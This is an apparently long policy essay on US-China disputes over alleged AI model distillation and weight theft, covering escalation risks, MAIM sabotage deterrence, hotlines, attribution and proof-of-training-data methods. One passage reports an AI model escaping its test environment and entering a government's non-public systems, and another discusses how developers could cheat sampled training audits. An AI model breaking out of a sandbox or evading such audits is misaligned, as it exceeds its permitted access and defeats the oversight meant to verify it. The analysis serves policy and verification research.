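If the dispute gets worse, it will most likely do so gradually. Washington would cite theft to justify wider controls, Beijing would retaliate against what it saw as an attempt to contain China, and Washington would respond in turn.

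China's government already describes the controls in these terms. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In July, Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) had reported Chinese experts saying much the same about the distillation charges. These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, because officials use nearly the same phrases about every American restriction.

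Beijing's reading is also partly correct. The Commerce Department says it wants to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models for national security reasons, so Chinese officials can accurately conclude that Washington is trying to slow China's AI development. But Washington did not invent the distillation charges for that purpose, since OpenAI and Anthropic described evidence from their own logs before the government took up the issue.

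Whether China would retaliate depends on how much harm a measure does. It answered the 2025 ownership rule with controls that threatened whole industries, but only promised action over the narrower sanctions on Ding's start-up. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has again threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, but said it hopes for a solution through consultation. The two presidents' talks on AI in 2026 give both governments a reason to hold back.

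The cycle could nevertheless sustain itself. A laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to train on a rival's answers, because each good answer saves it some computing. Tighter chip controls may therefore cause more distillation, which leads to more accusations. American officials could also take any outcome as proof that they were right and as a reason for more controls. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, officials can say that copying had sustained them, and if the models keep pace, officials can say that the copying continues by better-hidden routes. Officials could avoid this by deciding beforehand what result would change their minds.

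### Sabotage after a sudden advance

A government might instead respond to a suspected theft by damaging the rival's work. This would take several steps:

1. A rival releases or tests a model far stronger than expected.
2. Officials conclude that theft explains it.
3. They decide that the model is dangerous enough to justify an attack.
4. Their hackers sabotage the developer's data centre or its next training run.
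5. The rival works out who did it and hits back.

The dispute over Kimi K3 went through the first two steps within a week. Officials then threatened sanctions, but there is no public evidence that they considered sabotage.

A government that believes a rival's model was distilled has less reason to attack. If K3 is a copy of Fable, Anthropic is still ahead and Moonshot will have trouble overtaking it, as Bessent told his audience in Dallas. Moonshot had also published K3's weights, so no attack could have eliminated the model. Weight theft would be more dangerous. A rival that copied the best unreleased model would catch up overnight, and if it kept the stolen files on a few guarded machines, the victim might think it could still destroy them.

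The Stuxnet case shows what could follow. According to press reports that neither government has confirmed, the United States and Israel used this malicious program, which researchers discovered in 2010, to wreck about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers repeatedly disrupted the websites of dozens of American financial companies. U.S. prosecutors later charged seven Iranians, whom they accused of working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Many analysts believe these attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet. If so, Iran responded in kind and struck private companies, and the exchange did not lead to war.

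### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state about to build AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task would endanger its rivals, whether it used the system to dominate them or lost control of it. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded.

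The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could first spy on the project, then covertly sabotage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. Because every major power could do this to the others, none should expect a bid for AI dominance to succeed, so none should attempt one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities and make their projects more transparent to one another.

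RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) and doubted that sabotage would be as easy as the theory requires. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas MAIM depends on a first strike, possibly against a nuclear-armed country, over research that outsiders can barely see. The target could also spread its computing across many sites, keep copies of its model weights and resume training after an attack.

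In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold questions whether governments can see enough of rival AI projects for deterrence to work. They can count data centres by satellite, but they can't detect an important new training method that way. A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a project that wasn't one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or perfectly clear red lines. That was true in the Cold War, although the superpowers could at least count each other's missiles.

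Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raise a similar concern without discussing MAIM. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that a lead of several months could become a massive strategic advantage, and that this "AI Gap" could lead to strikes on an adversary's AI infrastructure. They add that nobody knows where states' red lines lie. A gap of several months already exists between the leading American and Chinese models, without any known attack. The danger they describe depends on AI becoming so valuable in war that a lead of a few months would decide the outcome.

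MAIM complicates theft claims mainly because it requires states to spy on rival laboratories. A government can't know when to sabotage a project unless it watches the project closely, and the best view is from inside the developer's network. A company that finds an intruder there cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to copy the weights, measure progress or plant code that would ruin a training run. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states break into one another's networks partly for defensive reasons, and that the victims cannot tell those intrusions from preparations for attack. A company might honestly report a theft when the intruder was only watching, or mistake a saboteur for an ordinary thief.

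### A theft claim during a military crisis

The third danger is that a claim of theft arises during a confrontation over something else. For example, China could blockade Taiwan in the same week that an American AI laboratory discovers intruders close to its model weights. American officials might link the two events, conclude that China is preparing to disable AI systems that the American armed forces rely on, and put those forces on higher alert. China might then take the alert as a sign that the United States is about to attack.

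The coincidence at the start is quite plausible. Intruders may have been in the network for months, and a crisis makes companies search their systems harder. American officials would remember Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they believe was preparing to disrupt essential services in a conflict. For similar reasons, officials in 1998 considered whether Iraq was behind the Solar Sunrise intrusions, and the suspicion did no harm because they waited for evidence. Waiting would be harder if they believed an attack was hours away.

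An accusation of distillation would be a much less likely trigger. Someone who buys Claude's answers through a reseller gets text and no access to Anthropic's systems, so the purchase does not help anyone disable them. Officials would have to confuse distillation with intrusion, which is easier when both are loosely called "theft". Beijing might take a public accusation made during a crisis as an attempt to prepare Americans for war, particularly since it already calls the distillation charges a pretext.

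The evidence on the last step, from alarm to attack, is fairly reassuring. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a war game in which 580 players advised a fictional government in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. They varied whether each side had a way of hacking the other's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Players who feared that their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who trusted their own hacking tools too much were a greater danger, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Fear of hacking also led some players to let subordinates launch nuclear weapons, which raises the risk of an unauthorised strike. A government confident that it could switch off a rival's AI systems might take similar risks.

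Governments have used force against hackers during existing armed conflicts. In May 2019, during an exchange of rockets and air strikes, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber operators. Generous and colleagues fear that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. They also ask whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if an army relied on their systems, and propose that governments agree on norms before the question arises in a war.

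### How often cyber incidents escalate

Most research on past cyber conflict suggests that hacking is unlikely to lead to war. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected publicly known cyber incidents between pairs of rival states. Only 20 of the 126 pairs had used cyber operations against each other, in 110 incidents across 45 disputes. Most incidents did limited damage, and Valeriano and Maness concluded that states were exercising restraint.

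A sample of 110 incidents is too small to rule out a rare disaster. Even if none had led to war, and each had carried the same independent risk of doing so, that risk could have been as high as about 2.7%. The data also include only operations that became public, and they end before AI models were worth stealing. The restraint may also partly reflect which operations governments chose, because they avoid those they expect to provoke a violent response.

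Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explain the pattern in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A government may not have a suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate, because getting into a particular network can take months. The effects of an attack are uncertain and often small. Using a capability can also expose it and deprive the government of a source of intelligence. A military response usually looks out of proportion to the harm.

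These reasons apply well to a stolen or distilled model. If American officials learned of Moonshot's internal distillation platform by getting into its network, they may already have the access needed for sabotage, but using it would probably end their ability to monitor the company. A weight theft that gave a rival a decisive military capability would weaken the argument about proportion, since the harm would no longer be small.

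Public opinion also appears to favour restraint after cyberattacks. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to a hypothetical attack, varying whether it was cyber, conventional or nuclear while keeping the damage comparable. Respondents were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after the other kinds. The public does not make these decisions, but leaders would find it easier to hold back if they believed that voters would tolerate restraint.

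This research reveals little about trade conflicts, because Valeriano and Maness counted cyber operations and the survey covered attacks. If one government responds to distillation with export controls and its rival retaliates with controls on rare earths, they can do each other great economic harm that would not appear in such data.

*Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), by Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, comes closest to addressing the problem of a disputed culprit. Their survey experiment varied the means of an attack, its damage, how certain investigators were of the attacker's identity and how long they took to establish it. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage, so people might demand a response even to a theft that had contributed little. Covertness had the largest effect, and respondents were less willing to retaliate when the attacker's identity was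 uncertain or took time to establish.

Doubt about the culprit therefore restrains the public, and officials can remove that doubt by sounding more certain than their evidence allows. The September advisory left some doubt with the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness", but Kratsios expressed none in his July accusation.

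## Measures that could reduce misperception

A government that discovers a theft, or thinks it has, can misjudge what the other side considers acceptable, who was responsible, how good the evidence is or how the accused will interpret its response. Governments have tried several ways of avoiding such mistakes in hacking and military disputes, and researchers have proposed others for AI, but each needs cooperation from someone who may not want to give it.

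| Measure | Mistake it could prevent | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits | Punishing conduct that the other government thought was acceptable | Both governments |
| Hotlines and contact points | Reading an accident or a company's act as a state's attack | Both governments |
| Outside checks on the evidence | Acting on an accusation that is wrong or overstated | The accuser |
| Records of how a model was trained | Blaming theft for abilities that a developer built itself | The accused |

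### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-theft

For years American and Chinese officials disagreed about which kinds of spying were acceptable. The United States accepted that states spy for national security but objected when they stole from foreign companies to help their own. Chinese officials saw less of a difference between the two because they regarded economic strength as part of national security.

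The agreement followed two years of American pressure. In May 2014 a grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398, part of the Chinese army, for hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. China called the charges fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues, so the accusation closed one of the few channels for discussing the problem. In August 2015 the *Washington Post* reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over such thefts. Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following month and sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate.

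On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold regular ministerial talks and to set up a hotline for cases that stalled. G20 leaders endorsed the same rule that November.

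In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye counted 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its interests. The monthly number had fallen from about 60 in early 2013 to a handful by May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and there are several other explanations for it:

- The indictments and the threat of sanctions had made commercial hacking more costly for Beijing.
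- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officers, some of whom may have been hacking for private clients.
- Hacking was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who hid their tracks better.
- FireEye saw only part of the activity, so hackers who changed their targets or tools could drop out of its count.

Part of the fall came before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused that part, although the pressure that led to the agreement might have. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the announcement.

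By 2018 American officials had concluded that the theft was continuing. The US Trade Representative said so in a report that the Trump administration used to justify tariffs. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, though he thought the agreement had reduced the number of attacks. A month later the Justice Department charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security and gained access to dozens of companies through the firms that managed those companies' networks. China denied the charges.

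The agreement reduced one kind of misunderstanding, because afterwards neither government could say it did not know what the other objected to. But the two governments had not agreed how to establish a breach, so the agreement did not help settle whether a particular theft had happened, and each American complaint still rested on the same kind of secret evidence as before.

The rule also depended on the purpose of a theft, which is a poor test for AI models because a company could sell a stolen model's services and an army could use the same model to plan operations. An intelligence agency that copied the weights could describe the theft as ordinary national-security espionage, which the agreement never covered. American agencies would also be reluctant to promise to stay out of Chinese laboratories.

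### Could governments draw a similar line around distillation?

A rule on distillation would start from more common ground than the 2015 agreement did. Kratsios has called ordinary distillation legitimate, and China's commerce ministry defends it as a neutral technique. The two governments could agree not to use false identities to collect answers from each other's models for training, or knowingly support anyone who does. Washington would get a rule that Beijing had accepted, while Beijing would get an assurance that training on published models is not theft, and perhaps a promise of notice before sanctions.

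The wording of the 2015 US-China agreement would cover few of the alleged campaigns, because it bound governments, and American agencies say only that Beijing probably knew what companies did. A useful rule would have to require each government to investigate one of its companies when the other government presented evidence against that company. The 2015 promise to answer requests for help came close, but left each government to decide what its own law allowed.

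Beijing could also ask why it should enforce an American company's sales policy. A rule against all concealed access would apply to Chinese programmers who buy Claude from resellers for ordinary work. Limiting the rule to concealed access for training would require proof of how the answers were used. If American providers openly sold some access in China under terms that barred training, concealment would be much stronger evidence of distillation, but the providers would have to reverse a policy they adopted partly for security reasons.

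Compliance would be easier to observe than it was after 2015, since every query passes through the provider's servers. But a fall in detected traffic would be as ambiguous as FireEye's count, because laboratories might have stopped or found better resellers. Provenance tests on the next generation of Chinese models would be a second measure that does not depend on detecting the traffic.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

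The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss such a rule. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua reported only that the talks had covered issues relating to AI. Stanciuc noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

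Trump and Xi approved the channel at their summit in Washington later that week, along with a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the official texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

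Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public document setting out who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had also written in October, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the governments still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and what would happen to a side that failed to report.

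The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The meeting included hand-holding and a brief hug but left the disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The new American rule on remote access to chips has the same date as the meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was still due that month.

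The channel is for incidents, and neither government has said whether a suspected theft counts as one. Bessent gave the example of one government warning the other about a serious incident involving its own models. After a theft, the victim would instead be asking what the other government had done, and a guilty government would probably deny it.

The channel could help more when nobody ordered the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the model had entered a Chinese AI developer's servers instead, Chinese officials would have seen an American laboratory breaking into a competitor and could reasonably have suspected espionage. A prompt American warning that a model had escaped its test environment would have given them another explanation to check, and they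 would have been more likely to believe it if it came before they found the intrusion.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They would model it on the maritime talks that the U.S. and Chinese militaries have held since 1998. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram recommends keeping the channel voluntary and limited to technical facts, and using it regularly between emergencies.

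Keeping the incident channel narrow would probably mean leaving distillation out. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) recounts Yuyuan Tantian's warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, and argues that the talks have to stay separate from the economic contest. If American officials used the channel for distillation complaints about Moonshot, the Chinese side would have a reason to stop answering. Those complaints fit better in the broader dialogue, while the theft of model weights could reasonably be raised in either.

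### Hotlines and contact points

Washington and Moscow set up the best-known hotline in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, both governments had wanted to talk but had no direct line. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegraph, and a runner collected them.

The United States and China agreed on a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it a targeting mistake, but many Chinese believed it was deliberate. Despite the agreement, President Jiang Zemin did not accept a call from President Clinton for a week.

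On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where Chinese authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts by telephone, and about twelve hours passed before a Chinese official met the American ambassador. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model had been running for three years but did not help during the crisis. The two sides later used them to review the collision.

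On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China said the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course and that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call. President Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If so, Xi needed time to find out what his own officials had done, as he might if a Chinese AI company were accused of model theft.

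In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod (2022) describes further hotline failures. The Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry agreed on a hotline in 2008, but nine years later the top American general was still asking for one that worked around the clock in a crisis. China had apparently cut off the line twice for long periods in protest at American actions. Axelrod, a political scientist who studies cooperation, objects that the line is most needed in times of tension. American officials say some of their Chinese counterparts compare such lines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed.

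A hotline between governments can work and still achieve little. NBC News reported that in October 2016 the Obama administration used its cyber channel with Moscow to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election and received a noncommittal reply.

A directory of official contacts is a more modest measure. Since May 2024 the United Nations has run one in which more than a hundred governments have named diplomats and technical officials whom other governments can call about cyber incidents. The UN tests it periodically by sending messages that the contacts have to answer. A small state that sees an attack coming through another country's servers can use the directory to find the right official, who may be able to confirm that criminals have hijacked the machines. A laboratory can't use it directly, because only governments have access.

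The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China, adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and 2016. One allows a member worried about an incident to request consultations to reduce the risk of misperception. Governments usually keep these consultations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many misunderstandings the talks have prevented. The measures do not restrain a government that attacks on purpose, as Russia did when its hackers disabled modems of the satellite company Viasat an hour before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

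### Checking an accusation before it spreads

An accuser can reduce mistakes without the accused's agreement. The simplest step is to present the evidence privately before naming anyone publicly, which gives the accused government a chance to correct an error. Axelrod recommends private responses because they make it easier for the other side to back down. In April 2026 American officials did this in the wrong order, reportedly sending the State Department's formal message to Beijing the day after the White House published its memorandum.

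Privately notifying the accused government before making a public accusation works better for distillation than for stolen weights. In a distillation case, the provider already holds the logs, so a warned laboratory cannot destroy them. A thief who has copied the weights can use the warning to move the files, so the victim would want to finish its investigation before giving notice. In either case the accused government may ignore the notice, so the accuser needs to set a date after which it will go public.

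Stating confidence levels makes readers less likely to mistake a guess for a finding. American intelligence agencies distinguish between likelihood, the chance that something is true, and confidence, the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. In a rare published disagreement in January 2017, the CIA and the FBI reported high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to improve Donald Trump's election chances, while the NSA reported only moderate confidence, so readers could see which part of the accusation was weaker.

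A confidence level is useful only if it applies to a specific claim. In February Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions to three companies, although the evidence it had published was stronger for some than for others. The September advisory could have given separate confidence levels for the claims that Moonshot had used Fable, that it had used false accounts and that Beijing had known. Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it was not.

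Accusers could also leave the judgement to a third party. In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a RAND study that Microsoft sponsored, John Davis and colleagues proposed a consortium of technical and legal experts from companies and universities to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its reasoning. They excluded governments because disputes between member governments would carry over into the consortium. Victims would invite the consortium to investigate and share their data with it.

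Critics argue that governments hold much of the best evidence and could not give it to the consortium. They add that the companies with the most expertise are mostly American, so Beijing would have little reason to see them as neutral, and that no one would be obliged to accept the findings. Kristen Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), prefers the present arrangement, in which governments, companies and researchers make accusations independently and can confirm or contradict one another. One bad mistake by a central body could discredit its later findings, and several independent investigators are less likely to make the same mistake.

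The closest precedent is the body that the UN Security Council created in 2015, with Russia's vote, to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Two years later, after it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. States that accept an impartial investigator in principle may reject it when it blames them or an ally.

An AI body could avoid some of these problems by limiting itself to technical tests and not deciding who had ordered a campaign. It could hold a provider's secret watermark key, inspect a sample of logs, run a provenance test and report only the result. Both sides would first have to agree on the method, the comparison models, the threshold and who would pay. This is easiest before a dispute, when neither side knows whom a strict threshold will favour.

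Nuclear test monitoring offers a partial precedent. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It sends the data to its members, who judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Seismic sensors can detect a test without permission from the accused or the accuser. Distillation is harder to monitor because almost all the useful evidence about an AI model belongs to one or the other.

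### Proof by the accused

An accused developer could try to show how it had trained its model. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set out how in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), building on earlier methods for proving who had trained a model. They call any such procedure a "proof of training data". In outline, theirs works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, the source of randomness and copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
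2. It publishes a hash of these records, a short string computed from them. Anyone who later receives the records can recompute the hash, so the developer cannot change them unnoticed.
3. If a dispute arises, the developer shows the records to a verifier, who picks some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.
4. The verifier also measures how well each checkpoint predicts the data that the model is supposed to have just seen. Models briefly remember recent data unusually well, so a missing bump suggests that the developer did not use the data it declared.

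Choi and her colleagues found that these checks caught a wide range of forgeries, including all the published attacks on earlier methods. The models they tested were far smaller than the ones in dispute.

Moonshot could have used such a proof in the dispute over Kimi K3. Because K3's basic training text reportedly predates Fable, a verifier would need to repeat only the later refinement, which usually takes much less computing. The verifier would then compare the refinement data with Anthropic's logs of Fable's answers. A simple comparison would miss answers that someone had reworded or used to train an intermediate model that wrote the data, so the verifier would also need the intermediate model's records.

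Checking only a sample of the training also makes it possible to cheat. If a developer hides a million distilled answers in one of a hundred segments of the training and the verifier repeats five segments chosen at random, the chance of catching it is 5%. The refinement stages are short enough that the verifier could repeat all of them. Reinforcement learning is awkward to repeat, though, because the model trains on answers it has just generated, so the developer would have to save those as well.

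Repeating a calculation on different chips gives slightly different rounding, and over many steps the differences grow until an honest developer appears to have cheated. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh have the developer record which way it rounded whenever a result was close to a rounding boundary. They obtained identical models on different types of Nvidia chip, the largest being a language model with 117 million weights.

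Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. The records contain a developer's data and methods, the secrets a rival would most like to have, so neither Moonshot nor Anthropic would give its records to an agency of the other's government.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are a partial answer because they can convince a verifier that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) applies them to training. For an image model with 10 million weights, proving a single training step on 16 images took 15 minutes, although anyone could check the proof in a fraction of a second. K3 has 280,000 times as many weights. If the time grew in proportion, proving one such step would take about eight years, and training involves a great many steps.

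Special chips could make it much cheaper to check how a model was trained. Some processors can already sign a record of the software they have run, and a developer could use such records to show that it had trained on the data it declared. But each side would have to trust the chip's maker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, and American officials would be just as wary of a record signed by a Huawei chip.

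Even an imperfect way for laboratories to prove their innocence would make a refusal to do so more informative. Suppose an official thinks it 50% likely that a laboratory distilled an American model, and the laboratory refuses to show its records. If 95% of guilty laboratories and 80% of innocent ones would refuse, because the records contain secrets, the refusal raises the official's estimate only to 54%. If a trusted auditor could check the records privately, so that only 20% of innocent laboratories but still 95% of guilty ones refused, the same refusal would raise it to 83%.

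Developers could start now by publishing a hash of each training set on the day it is final. This is the cheapest step, costing almost nothing, and it reveals nothing about the contents. The hash would establish the date of the training set, though it would not show that the developer had trained on that data alone. Much of the argument over Fable depended on such a date.

### Does openness teach thieves to hide?

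Intelligence officers and security teams object that every published detail helps the next thief. In Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model, secret improvements in detection can only help the defender, which gives the objection some support.

A well-known case partly supports the objection that publishing evidence helps hackers adapt. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on the Chinese army's Unit 61398, with more than 3,000 technical clues that other companies could use to find the hackers. The unit went quiet and abandoned much of its equipment. By May, Mandiant said, it was working again at 60 to 70% of its earlier level, with altered tools. But the hackers had lost months of work, and many victims had learned that they had been hacked. The report also gave outsiders evidence to examine, and the American indictment a year later named five officers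 of the same unit.

Most of the measures that would help with AI claims need less openness than this, because an auditor can check logs or a watermark key without publishing them. The accusers have also already published many of the signs they use to recognise a campaign. Most of what they have withheld is evidence that others would need to check whether they were right.

The objection to sharing evidence is strongest when the evidence comes from a person or a listening device inside the accused company, because even a private audit might expose the source. A government in that position can still act on what it knows, but it cannot persuade people who don't already trust it. It can avoid making matters worse by limiting its public claims to what others can check and raising the rest in private.
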